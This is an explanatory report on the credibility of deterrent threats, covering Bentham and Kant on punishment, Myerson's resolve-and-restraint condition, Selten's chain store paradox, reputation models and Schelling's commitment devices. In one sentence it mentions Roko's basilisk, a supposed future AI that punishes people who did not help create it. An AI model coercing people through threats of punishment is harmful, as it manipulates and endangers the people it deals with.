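# Can the Threat of Later Punishment Change Behaviour Now? Deterrence, Retribution and the Credibility of a Punisher with Nothing to Gain

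## What a deterrent threat is, and when carrying it out gains nothing

Deterrence means preventing an act by making someone expect punishment for it. Parents, courts and nuclear powers all rely on it. In this report, the threatener is the party that says it will punish, or that others believe will punish, and the target is the party whose behaviour the threatener wants to change. A deterrent threat can work only before it is carried out. If it works, there is nothing to punish. If it fails, the threatener must decide whether to punish anyway, which usually takes money, effort or lives and will not restore what the threatener has lost. A target who foresees this may well conclude that no punishment is coming.

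Economists, military strategists, philosophers and criminologists have worked on this problem, mostly with crime and war in mind. It also arises in odder cases, such as Roko's basilisk, the 2010 argument that a future AI would punish people who knew it might exist and did not help create it.

### The expectation does the work

Punishment comes after the offence, so it cannot have influenced the offence, and only what the target believed beforehand could have done so.

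*Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, a chapter of the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham's *Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), lists situations in which punishment cannot prevent an act. The legislator may have passed the law only after the act, or never told anyone about it. The offender may be an infant, insane or drunk, and so not influenced by the prospect of later pain. He may not realise that the law covers what he is doing, or he may face something just as bad if he obeys. In all these cases the punishment could hurt as much as ever, but the offender's expectation of it is not strong enough to deter him when he chooses.

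The expectation can also exist without the punishment. *The Rationale of Punishment*, a book drawn from Bentham's papers, separates the real punishment, which the offender suffers, from the apparent punishment, which the public believes he suffers. Leaving aside reform of the offender and compensation of the victim, the only reason to inflict real punishment is to produce the apparent punishment. If hanging a man in effigy frightened people just as well, it would be folly or cruelty to hang him in person. A state that punished every offender in secret would cause much suffering for very little benefit.

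So a test of deterrence should examine what people believe about punishment. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, distinguishes studies of whole populations from studies of individuals. The first kind might test whether states with a death penalty have less crime, while the second tests whether people who think punishment is more likely commit fewer offences. Population studies often assume that offenders weigh the risk of punishment, but don't measure how likely anyone thinks punishment is. A low crime rate in a state with harsh punishments is then hard to interpret, because residents may not know how harsh the punishments are.

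### The condition for deterrence

Suppose the target would gain G by offending and would lose L from the punishment. Let p₁ be the chance, in the target's own estimate, that punishment will follow if it offends, and p₀ the chance that the same punishment will fall on it even if it behaves. Offending is then worth G − p₁L on average, and behaving is worth −p₀L. A target that goes by these averages holds back when

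(p₁ − p₀) × L > G.

The simplest versions of the formula leave out p₀ and multiply the penalty by the chance of suffering it. The economist Roger Myerson, in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (2018), instead states that the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the chance of punishment after a provocation minus the chance of punishment without one. If someone expects a beating whatever he does, the beating gives him no reason to behave well, however certain and painful it is. Myerson credits the underlying ideas to Thomas Schelling, the economist and strategist whose work on threats dates from 1960.

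A deterrent threat therefore contains a promise, and the target has to believe both the threat and the promise. Myerson calls the two requirements resolve and restraint. He suggests that weak states have more trouble convincing others of their resolve, because everyone knows that fighting is dangerous for them. Powerful states have more trouble with restraint. They can bear the losses from fighting, so an adversary may suspect that they will attack, or raise their demands, even if it gives way. The formula also counts against the idea that a threatener gains by being unpredictable, because vague menace raises p₀ along with p₁. Myerson grants that the time and place of a reprisal should come as a surprise, but its size and the conditions for it should be as clear as possible.

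The size of the penalty also matters. If L is smaller than G, even certain punishment will not deter. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham regarded a punishment too small to outweigh the profit of the offence as wasted.

### A worked example

Take a target that gains 4 by offending. The offence costs the threatener 6. Punishing costs the threatener a further 3 and the target 10. There are three possible outcomes:

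| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No offence | 0 | 0 |
| Offence, no punishment | −6 | +4 |
| Offence, then punishment | −9 | −6 |

If the target trusts the threatener to leave it alone when it behaves, p₀ is zero and offending is worth 4 − 10p₁. This is negative only when p₁ is above 40 percent, so the threat deters only a target that thinks punishment for offending is at least that likely. Less trust raises this threshold. A target that sees a 30 percent chance of suffering the same punishment while innocent will hold back only if it puts the chance after an offence above 70 percent. If p₀ is above 60 percent, even certain punishment for offending cannot deter the target.

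Now suppose the target has offended. The threatener has lost 6 and cannot recover it, and punishing would mean losing another 3. It ends with −9 if it punishes and −6 if it doesn't, so it does better not to punish.

Yet before the offence, the threatener stood to gain the whole 6 if the target believed it would punish. It wants the target to expect a punishment that it will not want to carry out when the time comes. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, describes threats as having a "built-in implausibility", because carrying them out is usually irrational or leaves the threatener worse off. The threatener lacks credibility, which is the degree to which the target expects it to carry out the threat if the threat fails to deter.

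The numbers depend on strong assumptions. The example assumes that the threatener always notices the offence, whereas ordinarily p₁ combines the chance that the offender is caught with the chance that whoever catches him then punishes him. Police struggle mostly with the first, while credibility, as used here, concerns the second. The example also has no onlookers and no second round. With these added, punishing may benefit the threatener after all. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), that reprisals cannot undo the deed but can leave the aggressor with a net loss and so weaken the incentive next time.

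That rationale raises a moral problem. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, Finkelstein (2022) imagines that the police catch more fleeing suspects under a rule that lets them use deadly force than under a rule that lets them only threaten it. She writes that it is tempting to defend the rule allowing deadly force by its effect on other potential wrongdoers. That defence would justify the shooting in the aggregate, even if nothing could justify it against the particular man running away.

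### Warnings, empty threats and demands

Suppose instead that punishing the target also lets the threatener recover goods worth 5. After an offence, the threatener now ends with −4 if it punishes and −6 if it does not, so it will punish. If it announces this beforehand, it is giving a warning, because it is reporting what it would do even if it had said nothing. A target that knows the payoffs already has reason to believe the warning. With the original numbers, the same announcement is an empty threat, meaning one that the threatener would have no reason to carry out if it failed to deter. The threatener may be sincere, and the threat may still work, since the target may misjudge the payoffs or not want to gamble. But the threatener cannot point to its own later interest as the reason to believe the threat.

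Schelling coined the word "compellence" for a threat meant to make the target do something, rather than refrain from doing it. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, because the target decides when, if ever, to cross the line. A compellent threat needs a deadline, and it is hard to choose one that gives the target enough time to comply but not so much that it can ignore the threat. The demand can also be less clear, since "go back" does not specify how far, while "stop where you are" needs no further detail. The threatener often has to start inflicting the harm and continue until the target gives in, so it must be harm that the threatener can itself tolerate for that long.

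Schelling illustrates this problem using a scene from the film *A High Wind in Jamaica*. A pirate captain holds a knife to a prisoner's throat to learn where the money is. The prisoner keeps quiet and the mate laughs, because all three know that a man with a cut throat cannot tell them where it is.

Restraint is also harder to promise in compellence. A deterrent threatener shows its restraint every day that the target stays put and goes unpunished. A compellent threatener has to persuade the target that it will not demand more once its first demand is met, and it may have little evidence to offer except its past record. Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats* reports that scholars widely believe compellence is harder than deterrence, and collects their explanations. Schelling attributed the difficulty to the burden of moving first. Others have argued that giving in to a compellent threat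 invites further demands, or that such threats are more likely to offend national honour.

Extortion is a narrower idea. It is a threat to do harm, made only to extract a benefit, that the threatener would not carry out if the target could not be influenced. Suppose a factory offers to stop dumping waste in a river if the villagers downstream pay it. If dumping is the cheapest way to get rid of the waste, the factory would dump even if there were no villagers, and its offer is ordinary bargaining, however unpleasant. If dumping costs more than the alternatives and the factory would do it only because the villagers might pay, the offer is extortion. If the villagers then refuse, the factory is in the same position as the threatener in the worked example after the offence, because it would lose something by carrying out the threat and gain nothing.

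An extortionist might carry out a threat for the sake of its reputation, but the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that doing so can help or hurt its position with other parties. It looks ruthless, so people will take its next threat more seriously, but it also shows that nobody should cooperate with it, and it loses whatever it might have gained from later trade.

### Bentham, Kant and the punisher who does not ask what punishment achieves

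Philosophers have long disagreed about what justifies punishment, and people who accept different classic answers make very different threateners. Duindam's *How can punishment be justified?* describes forward-looking theories, which justify punishment by the good it will do, and backward-looking or retributive theories, which justify it by what the wrongdoer deserves.

Bentham is the model of the first kind. "All punishment in itself is evil", he wrote in *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, and a legislator should allow it only where it promises to prevent some greater evil. In his view, its most important benefit is the example it sets for others, which grows with the number of people tempted to offend. The worked example involves no other people and no future encounter, so punishing would add 3 to the threatener's losses and 10 to the target's without preventing anything. Bentham counted the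 injured party's satisfaction as a benefit, but he denied that it could ever equal the pain of the punishment, so it could not justify the punishment.

Immanuel Kant took the opposite view in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, in a passage that Duindam reprints. He held that a court may punish a man only because he has committed a crime, and never merely as a means to someone's benefit, including his own. Kant imagined an island people who agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. He argued that before leaving they must execute the last murderer in their prison, so that he receives what his deeds deserve and the guilt for his crime does not cling to them. The execution could not protect their society, which would no longer exist. It could still prevent a crime, since a freed murderer could kill again elsewhere, and Bentham might have supported it for that reason. But Kant's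 argument would apply equally to a murderer too ill to harm anyone.

The islanders' threat is credible, whether or not carrying it out is ethical. Suppose the threatener in the example also has a retributive motive, and seeing an offender get his deserts is worth 4 to it. After the offence it ends with −5 if it punishes and −6 if it does not, so it punishes. It would do so for any value above 3, which is what it loses by punishing. Kant would have refused to weigh desert against loss in this way, and a punisher who agreed with him would ignore the 3 altogether. He considered a proposal to spare a condemned man who agrees to undergo dangerous medical experiments, and said that a court would reject it with contempt, because justice that can be bought is no longer justice.

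Retributivism also helps with restraint. Kant forbade punishing anyone who does not deserve it, so his court would punish an innocent person only by mistake. Duindam contrasts this with a state that punishes a woman it knows is innocent because the public believes her guilty and the spectacle will deter others. Some utilitarian theories would allow this. Subjects who knew their state reasoned this way would have to raise their estimate of p₀, and the threat of punishment would deter them less. The retributivist therefore does better on both terms of Myerson's difference, although he does not aim to deter.

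A purely forward-looking punisher has a problem with the first term, for the reason shown in the example. Its principles require it to stop as soon as punishment has no further use, and a target who knows those principles can work out when that will be. The preference for apparent over real punishment makes the problem worse, because people who know that their rulers would rather hang effigies will start to doubt that the hangings are real.

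A retributive motive can make a threat more credible only if the punisher sincerely thinks the act being deterred is wrong, so it doesn't help someone demand money from a person who has done no harm. The target also has to know that the punisher is retributive, and a threatener who cares only about the future effects of punishment has an obvious reason to pretend to be.

Combining the two theories does not necessarily help either. In one common hybrid, which Duindam describes, punishment is permissible because the offender deserves it, and the reason to inflict it is its usefulness to society. A threatener who holds that view is permitted to punish after the offence in the example but still has no reason to spend the 3. Some scholars, most influentially B. Sharon Byrd, read Kant himself as combining the two theories. *Against the Hybrid Interpretation of Kant's Theory of Punishment* (Pickering,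 2020) finds weak textual evidence for the consequentialist half of that reading and none for the retributivist half.

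## The game-theoretic case against empty threats, and the reputation model

Game theorists solve the worked example by backward induction, which means working out the last move and then reasoning back to the earlier ones. The threatener moves last, and after an offence it does better not to punish. The target can foresee this. It gets 4 by offending and 0 by behaving, so it offends. Nothing the threatener announces beforehand changes these payoffs.

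The condition for deterrence uses the target's own estimate of p₁, the chance of punishment after an offence. A target that knows the payoffs can calculate that p₁ is zero. A harsher penalty does not change this, since the threatener would still lose 3 by inflicting it. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, makes the same point about nuisance lawsuits. A plaintiff with a weak case sues hoping the defendant will pay to avoid a trial. But a trial would cost the plaintiff more than he can expect to win, so he will drop the case if the defendant refuses to settle. The defendant can safely refuse, even if a trial would cost him ten times what it would cost the plaintiff.

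### Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection

In game theory, a strategy is a plan for what a player would do at every point where it might have to choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own. The backward induction leads to a Nash equilibrium in which the target offends and the threatener never punishes.

The example has a second Nash equilibrium, in which the threatener plans to punish any offence and the target does not offend. The target gets 0 and would get −6 by offending, so it has no reason to change. The threatener also gets 0, the most it can get in this game. Its plan does not lower its payoff, because the target never offends and the threatener never has to punish.

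That equilibrium describes successful deterrence, but it depends on a plan that the threatener would abandon if it had to carry it out. Reinhard Selten, a German economist who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on game theory, proposed a stricter standard, which Econlib's biography of him dates to 1965. A subgame is the part of a game that follows from a single decision, provided that every player knows when play has reached that point. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame and in the whole game. Each player's plan must therefore be its best one at every point, including points that the players never reach.

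The example has two subgames, the whole game and the threatener's decision after an offence. Punishing is not the threatener's best choice after an offence, so the equilibrium in which the threat of punishment deters the target is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is the one in which the target offends.

Another reason to distrust the deterrence equilibrium, Rasmusen argues, is that it breaks down when there is a small chance of mistakes. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the target offends by accident. Planning to punish then lowers the threatener's expected payoff by 0.03. If the target is otherwise going to behave, the plan brings nothing in return, so the threatener would rather drop it.

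This argument does not apply to a threatener that can bind itself in advance. Rasmusen recommends modelling any such commitment as an earlier move in the game, so that readers can judge whether it is feasible and what the player would lose by making it. Accepting the weaker kind of equilibrium would mean assuming that every threatener can bind itself at no loss.

### Twenty towns

The example has only one target and one encounter, so it leaves out an obvious reason to punish. A shop that prosecutes a thief at a loss may be trying to deter the next one. Selten devised a game in which this reasoning ought to work, but found that it fails by the standard of subgame perfection.

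He presented the game in *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974), a working paper that he published in a journal in 1978. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one potential competitor. The competitors decide one after another whether to enter the market. If one enters, the chain either accommodates it and shares the market or fights it with a price war. Everyone sees every move, and the chain wants the largest total over the 20 towns. The payoffs in each town are:

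| What happens in the town | Chain | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Entrant comes in, chain accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| Entrant comes in, chain fights | 0 | 0 |

The chain seems to have good reason to fight early on. Each fight costs it 2 compared with accommodating, and each competitor that stays away gains it 3. In *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, Trockel (1986) imagines that the chain scares off nine competitors by fighting the first seven entrants. The chain earns 45 from those nine towns alone, whereas accommodating all 20 entrants would earn it 40.

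In town 20, the last town, the chain has no later competitor to deter, so it will accommodate. The last competitor knows this and will enter, whatever happened in the other 19 towns. In town 19, the only reason to fight would be to keep the last competitor out, but that competitor will enter anyway. The chain therefore accommodates in town 19, and the competitor there enters too. The same reasoning applies to town 18, and so on back to town 1. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, all 20 competitors enter, the chain never fights, and it earns 40 out of a possible 100. Adding more towns would not help the chain, as long as everyone knows which is the last.

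Selten found no flaw in this argument, but he expected even well-informed players to disobey it. He found it more convincing that a chain would fight its early challengers, that later ones would be deterred, and that it would start sharing markets only near the end. He called this conflict between plausible behaviour and game-theoretic reasoning a "disturbing disagreement", and suggested that it arises because human rationality is limited. He sketched a theory in which people make decisions at three levels, not all equally rational, so that someone can understand the whole induction and still not act on it.

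### Evidence that the entrants ignore

Selten's explanation accepts the induction as a correct account of how perfectly rational players would act. Others thought the problem was what the induction requires those players to believe.

Suppose the chain has fought each of the first 15 entrants. By the logic of the induction, the sixteenth should still be certain that the chain will accommodate it, even though the same prediction has failed 15 times. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, trace this to an assumption of common knowledge. Every firm knows that accommodating is the chain's best response to entry, every firm knows that the others know it, and so on, so no firm can learn anything from the chain's behaviour.

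Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, objected to the equilibrium analysis itself. He thought a player should treat other people's later moves like chance events, assigning each a probability and choosing whatever does best on average. In his example, a player can take a certain sum or let a stranger choose between giving both of them nothing and giving the player a million dollars and himself one dollar. By backward induction, the player should turn down any certain sum below a million, because the stranger would rather have a dollar than nothing. Rosenthal put this choice to various people, telling them that the stranger was very sensible and would remain anonymous, and they were always willing to settle for something less than a million.

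Their caution seems reasonable. Rosenthal points out that a later player may make a mistake, may not think the game worth analysing fully, or may have a different idea of what is rational. He also asks whether someone who has just seen another player make a move that belongs to no equilibrium, as the sixteenth entrant has, should ignore it when predicting that player's next move.

Small doubts about what the other player will do can have large effects in a long game. In another of Rosenthal's examples, two players take turns either ending the game or passing the move to the other, and backward induction predicts that the first player will end it immediately. Rosenthal instead assumes that the more a player gains from the better option, the more likely they are to choose it. At the last move, the player still has a 10 percent chance of making the worse choice, which is to pass. This makes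 passing less unattractive one move earlier, when the chance of it is 22 percent. At still earlier moves, passing becomes certain.

Rosenthal expected doubts to build up in the same way in the chain store game and to keep many competitors out, but he left out the details, which matter because the two games differ. If estimates depend only on the payoffs at stake, fighting in town 19 leaves the chain exactly 2 worse off, since the last competitor faces the same payoffs whether or not the chain has just fought. The same is true in every earlier town, so the doubts never build up unless competitors also treat a past fight as a sign that the chain will fight again.

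### A small chance that the chain likes fighting

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, gave entrants a reason to do so. They credit Rosenthal with the idea that Selten's game leaves out the entrants' uncertainty. In their version, the entrants think the chain is probably an ordinary one, which loses by fighting, but might be a tough one, which gains by it. A tough chain could have unusual costs, or its owner could enjoy a price war. A retributive threatener would be tough in the same sense, because it cares more about seeing an offender get what he deserves than about what it loses by punishing him.

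An entrant's payoff is 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the chain accommodates it, and b − 1 if it enters and the chain fights, where b is between 0 and 1. An ordinary chain's payoff is a, which is greater than 1, if the entrant stays out, 0 if the chain accommodates and −1 if the chain fights. Selten's payoffs fit this pattern with b = 0.5 and a = 1.5 after rescaling, which affects nobody's choices. The worked example of the threatener and its target fits it with b = 0.4 and a = 2.

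A tough chain always fights, so a single accommodation proves that the chain is ordinary. From then on, Selten's induction applies and everyone enters. Before it has accommodated an entrant, an ordinary chain's choice depends on p, the probability entrants assign to its being tough, and n, the number of towns left, including the present one.

The analysis starts with the last town, where n = 1. An ordinary chain accommodates there, and only a tough one fights. If it enters, the entrant gets b − 1 with probability p and b otherwise, an average of b − p. It stays out if p is greater than b.

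With two towns left, suppose that *p* is less than *b*, so that the last entrant will come in unless it learns something new. An ordinary chain cannot have a policy of always fighting the present entrant, because both types would then fight, the last entrant would learn nothing from it, and the chain would have lost 1 for no gain. It cannot have a policy of always giving way either. A fight would then prove that the chain was tough and keep the last entrant out, so an ordinary chain would want to fight, losing 1 now to gain *a* later. An ordinary chain must therefore fight some of the time, just often enough that the last entrant, after seeing a fight, puts the probability that the chain is tough at exactly *b* and is indifferent between coming in and staying out.

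Let F be the overall chance that the chain fights the present entrant, counting both types. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives p/F as the estimate after a fight. Setting this equal to b gives F = p/b. The present entrant expects b − F from entering, so it stays out if F is greater than b, which happens when p is greater than b².

The argument repeats for longer games. With n towns left, a fight must raise the estimate to bⁿ⁻¹, which makes F = p/bⁿ⁻¹. The entrant stays out if F is greater than b, so entry is unprofitable whenever

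p > bⁿ.

Kreps and Wilson state the same rule. Since b is less than 1, the belief needed to deter an entrant shrinks rapidly as the number of remaining towns grows:

| Towns left | b = 0.4 (the worked example) | b = 0.5 (Selten's payoffs) | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% | 81% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 12% |

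Kreps and Wilson give the example of a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is tough. They write that the entrant stays out when more than ten towns remain, because the chain is sure to fight. This agrees with the formula for b = 0.5. The threshold at ten towns is 1 in 1,024, so the entrant already stays out at that point, although an ordinary chain would fight only about half the time. With 11 towns left, it would always fight. At the start of Selten's game, with 20 towns, a suspicion of about one in a million is enough to keep the entrant out.

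The column for b = 0.9 is a reason not to read too much into these figures. When entrants have a lot to gain and little to lose, a one-in-a-thousand suspicion deters no one unless there are at least 66 towns.

Kreps and Wilson also trace a game in which b is 0.5 and the entrants start with a 10 percent suspicion. Over Selten's 20 towns, the first 17 competitors stay out. The eighteenth enters because the threshold there is 12.5 percent. An ordinary chain fights it with probability one third. If the chain gives way, the last two competitors enter as well. If it fights, their suspicion rises to 25 percent, and the next competitor is indifferent between entering and staying out. With Selten's payoffs, an ordinary chain can expect 91 from the whole game, compared with 40 under the original induction. This pattern of play is very close to the behaviour Selten found plausible.

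The result depends on how entrants interpret the chain's behaviour. Kreps and Wilson assume that a fight never makes entrants think the chain less tough. Without that assumption there are other equilibria, including one in which even a tough chain gives way because the next entrant would take a fight as a sign of weakness. They dismiss this equilibrium as not very sensible, which seems fair, but rationality alone does not rule it out. Dismissing it also requires a judgement about how people interpret behaviour.

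### Other kinds of doubt

In Milgrom and Roberts's main model, a chain that chooses its response loses by fighting in any single market. But entrants think there is a small chance that the chain instead follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. A chain that does choose will then fight early entrants to pass for one that follows the aggressive rule. This can deter later entrants even if they don't believe that anyone enjoys fighting. Milgrom and Roberts define a player's reputation as the beliefs about its unknown characteristics that others use to predict its behaviour.

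Deterrence may need even less doubt than this. Kreps and Wilson report Milgrom's observation that it can work even when every entrant knows that the chain is ordinary, provided the entrants are unsure whether the others know it. Each then fears that the chain will fight for the sake of its reputation with the others. Selten's argument requires common knowledge that the chain is ordinary, which Kreps and Wilson consider a very strong assumption about real life.

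It is harder to establish whether actual firms behave like this. Many economists had argued that predatory price wars are irrational, because the predator loses money and its rivals know that the low prices cannot last. Econlib's biography of Selten cites John McGee, who found no evidence of predatory pricing in the trial record of the Standard Oil case, supposedly one of the best-documented examples. On the other side, Milgrom and Roberts cite government inquiries in Britain and the United States, which found that shipping companies had used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, though they admit that it is difficult to tell whether the companies were trying to deter anyone else. They also describe the fierce price wars Procter & Gamble met when it took its Folger's coffee into the eastern United States, and suggest that these may have been central to its decision at the time not to enter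 the New York City market.

The rarity of price wars is weak evidence against the reputation models, because fights would be rare if nobody believed the threat and also if nearly everybody did. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, as entrants' doubts shrink towards zero, the chance of a price war also shrinks towards zero, but the chance that the threat deters entry need not. Experimenters have since run the chain store game in laboratories, and political scientists have looked for similar effects between states, where the same ambiguity arises.

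### What a reputation requires

An ordinary punisher in these models takes a loss now for the sake of later gains, so it needs later targets whose obedience might make up for the loss, and it must value those gains enough. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a chain store that discounts the future steeply gives way to the first entrant. With the payoffs of the worked example, this happens when the threatener values its next encounter at less than a third of the present one, because even an endless run of obedient targets would then be worth less to it than what it loses by punishing once.

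The later targets need not be different people, since Kreps and Wilson find the same equilibrium when a single entrant has repeated chances to enter. If that entrant's payoffs are also uncertain, however, it too has a reason to build a reputation, in its case for entering however often the chain fights. The two sides then play a version of chicken, each taking losses in the hope that the other will give way first. A threat that would have kept out an entrant with known payoffs leads instead to a long fight.

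If no encounter is known in advance to be the last, backward induction cannot begin, and a punisher may be able to deter entrants even when they have no doubt about its type. A chain that faces an unending series of entrants can credibly threaten to fight them all. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, explains that a constant chance of ending after each round has much the same effect as an endless game, because the expected future never gets shorter. An uncertain ending does not have this effect if it must come before some fixed date, because the time remaining still runs out. But if the players in an endless game are patient enough, almost any pattern of behaviour can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, including one in which everybody enters and the chain never fights, so the theory allows for deterrence but does not predict it.

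Later targets also have to find out what the punisher did. In both 1982 models, every entrant sees all earlier moves. A punishment nobody hears about harms the punisher just as much but builds no reputation. Long periods without any offence do not build one either, at least in Kreps and Wilson's model, where the estimate p stays the same when no competitor enters a town. The first 17 competitors in their example learn nothing about the chain and stay out because of the suspicion they had at the start.

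Deterrence still requires that suspicion. If it is common knowledge that the chain is ordinary, p is zero and cannot exceed bⁿ, however many towns there are. Once a chain has given way, entrants know it is ordinary, and p stays at zero.

Trockel thought the 1982 models did not answer Selten's question, because they depend on doubt and Selten had asked what fully informed players would do. He agreed that real entrants usually lack full information, and thought that nobody who models real markets need worry about the paradox. In his alternative, the chain chooses its response in each town before it learns whether the competitor will enter. The competitor must then guess what the chain has already chosen, and over a long series of towns a deterrence equilibrium can pass a test similar to subgame perfection. However, it passes because the chain can no longer change its mind after seeing an actual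 entrant, and the threat was empty because the chain could do so.

When only one encounter remains, n equals 1 and the threshold returns to b. In the worked example, the target holds back only if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 40 percent, as in the original condition for deterrence. But this must now be the chance that the threatener is a type that gains by punishing, because an ordinary threatener will not punish when no later target will learn from the punishment. That is true even if the threatener has punished every previous offender, though such a record may have raised the target's estimate.

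## Ways of binding oneself to punish

Even in a last encounter, an ordinary threatener can make its threat credible by binding itself, before the target acts, to punish later. Schelling (1960) built his theory of threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* on this possibility. He observed that a threatener with no incentive to punish, before or after the event, still has an incentive to bind itself to punish if it thinks the threat may succeed.

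A commitment is a step that binds the threatener to punish, either by removing the option of not punishing or by making that option worse for the threatener than punishing. Schelling described commitment in game-theoretic terms as a player visibly and irreversibly reducing some of its own payoffs.

Suppose the threatener in the worked example leaves a deposit with a third party, who will return it unless an offence goes unpunished. The target's payoffs stay the same, but the threatener's change:

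| Outcome | Threatener, no deposit | Threatener, deposit of 2 | Threatener, deposit of 5 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offence, no punishment | −6 | −8 | −11 | +4 |
| Offence, then punishment | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 |

The deposit has to be larger than the 3 that punishing costs. With a deposit of 5, the threatener would rather punish than forfeit the money. The target can work this out and does not offend, so the threatener gets its deposit back and ends with 0 instead of −6. With a deposit of 2, the threatener would still rather not punish, so the target offends and the threatener loses 8 instead of 6.

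Even a sufficient deposit is risky, because the target may still offend through error or stubbornness, in which case the threatener loses 9. Without the deposit, the threatener is certain to lose 6, so in this example the deposit is worth making unless the chance of such an offence is above two thirds.

### Reputations, contracts, agents and burnt bridges

A threatener can stake its reputation by announcing publicly that it will punish. Like the deposit, this gives the threatener more to lose by not punishing, provided that it expects to have later dealings. Schelling suggests dividing a large threat into a series of small ones. A donor country that threatens to end all aid may not be believable, because ending it would hurt both sides. If the donor makes a small cut for each small misuse of funds, it can show early on that it carries out its threats.

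The reputation at stake may belong to a group. Schelling quotes an old history of India on the Bhats and Chárans, bards who escorted treasure through dangerous country. If robbers approached, the bard threatened to wound himself and finally to kill himself, and most robbers feared being to blame for his death. A bard who killed himself could not benefit from his reputation in later encounters, but according to that history the bards never hesitated, because the standing of their caste depended on their carrying out the threat.

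A reputation with the target alone may also be enough. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) imagines two players who meet twice. In the first meeting, each can gain 20 by being aggressive instead of friendly. In the second, they get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive, and neither wants to be friendly alone. Each can threaten to be aggressive in the second meeting if the other was aggressive in the first. The threat is credible because aggression is the best reply to expected aggression, and it deters because the later loss of 30 exceeds the gain of 20. The threat works only because the second meeting has both a good and a bad equilibrium. Even then, after an aggressive first meeting, both players would gain by agreeing to forget it and be friendly.

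The deposit is a contract with a third party, who enforces the penalty. Myerson objects that if the enforcer is the state, this assumes what needs explaining, because officials also have to punish when they might prefer not to. He answers that the privileges of high office last only while other people recognise the holder, and an official who neglects his duties may lose that recognition.

A threatener can delegate the decision to punish to an agent whose salary or business reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who loses nothing by doing so. Schelling cites extortionists who employ thugs and sadists as collectors. A firm that hands unpaid debts to a collection agency also makes itself unavailable to hear the debtors' pleas. But if the threatener can dismiss the agent after the offence, the target need only consider what the threatener will want at that point.

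Finally, the threatener can make its own retreat impossible. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight if the enemy keeps advancing. Schelling compares this with the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", under which the blame for a collision falls on whoever could still have prevented it when the other party no longer could. The threatener tries to leave the target with the last chance to prevent the fight.

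This device is harder to use for threats of later punishment. An army with its back to a river need do nothing more to bring about a clash, but punishing an offence normally requires a further act, which the threatener can always fail to perform. To remove that option, the threatener needs a mechanism that punishes without any further decision, such as a system of automatic nuclear retaliation or a computer program whose source code the target can read.

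### Leaving something to chance

A threatener who says "I may punish you" seems to have kept the choice for himself, and the target can guess that he will choose not to. Schelling argued that such a threat can still work if the outcome is partly outside the threatener's control. You won't believe a man in a rowing boat who says he will drown you both unless you row, but you might if he starts rocking the boat, because it could tip over even though neither of you wants it to.

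A threatener can also make a terrible threat smaller by leaving punishment to chance. In the worked example, the target holds back if the chance of punishment is above 40 percent, so a device that punishes a random 45 percent of offences is enough to deter it. If the target offends anyway, the threatener loses 7.35 on average, compared with 9 if it had bound itself to punish every time.

Schelling applied the idea to war. A country may not be willing to start a nuclear war over a small attack on an ally, but it may be willing to fight a small war that could get out of hand. The threat of local resistance can therefore deter even an attacker who expects to win the local fight. He called the deliberate creation of such a risk brinkmanship, and compared the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery as one goes down. An adversary who calls a bluff learns that the threat was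 empty, but one who defies a real risk and survives has little reason to think it was small, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the next one safe.

But a risky threat can lead to punishment even when the target has behaved. Schelling's examples are a gun that fires before the victim can hand over his money and a watchdog that bites passers-by. Such accidents raise p₀, the chance of punishment without an offence, and so weaken the reason to obey. They matter most in compellence, where the threatener often has to start running the risk before the target has time to comply.

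### What the target can do

According to Schelling, the target's best defence is to act before anyone makes the threat, because the threatener then has neither an incentive nor a commitment to retaliate.

The target of a threat can also bind itself. A police officer who writes a car's licence number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver cannot give in to the driver's threats, because he can no longer erase the number. Time locks protect bank staff in much the same way. A compulsory secret ballot prevents voters from proving how they voted, so someone who wants to intimidate them cannot tell whom to punish. In the condition for deterrence, p₁ and p₀ become equal, so the threat gives the voter no reason to obey.

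Being unreachable can also protect people from threats. Schelling suggests that a law confining a kidnapped person's friends and relatives would leave the kidnapper with nobody to ask for ransom, though he admits this may be impractical. His example of someone who makes the mistake of being reachable is the sister of a condemned prisoner in Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo, the acting ruler, has no reason to torture the prisoner until she comes to plead for her brother's life, which gives Angelo someone to threaten. He propositions her, and when she refuses, he threatens to torture her brother unless she gives in.

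A target who cannot understand a threat may be safer than one who can, because a threatener who sees that a threat will have no effect will probably not make it. Schelling recalls the British and American diplomats who tried to warn Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s, that his obstinacy over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company could ruin his country. They apparently could not tell whether he understood them. Schelling compares this to threatening a new puppy with death if it wets the floor. But the target has to show its incomprehension before the threatener is committed, since refusing to listen after that only harms them both.

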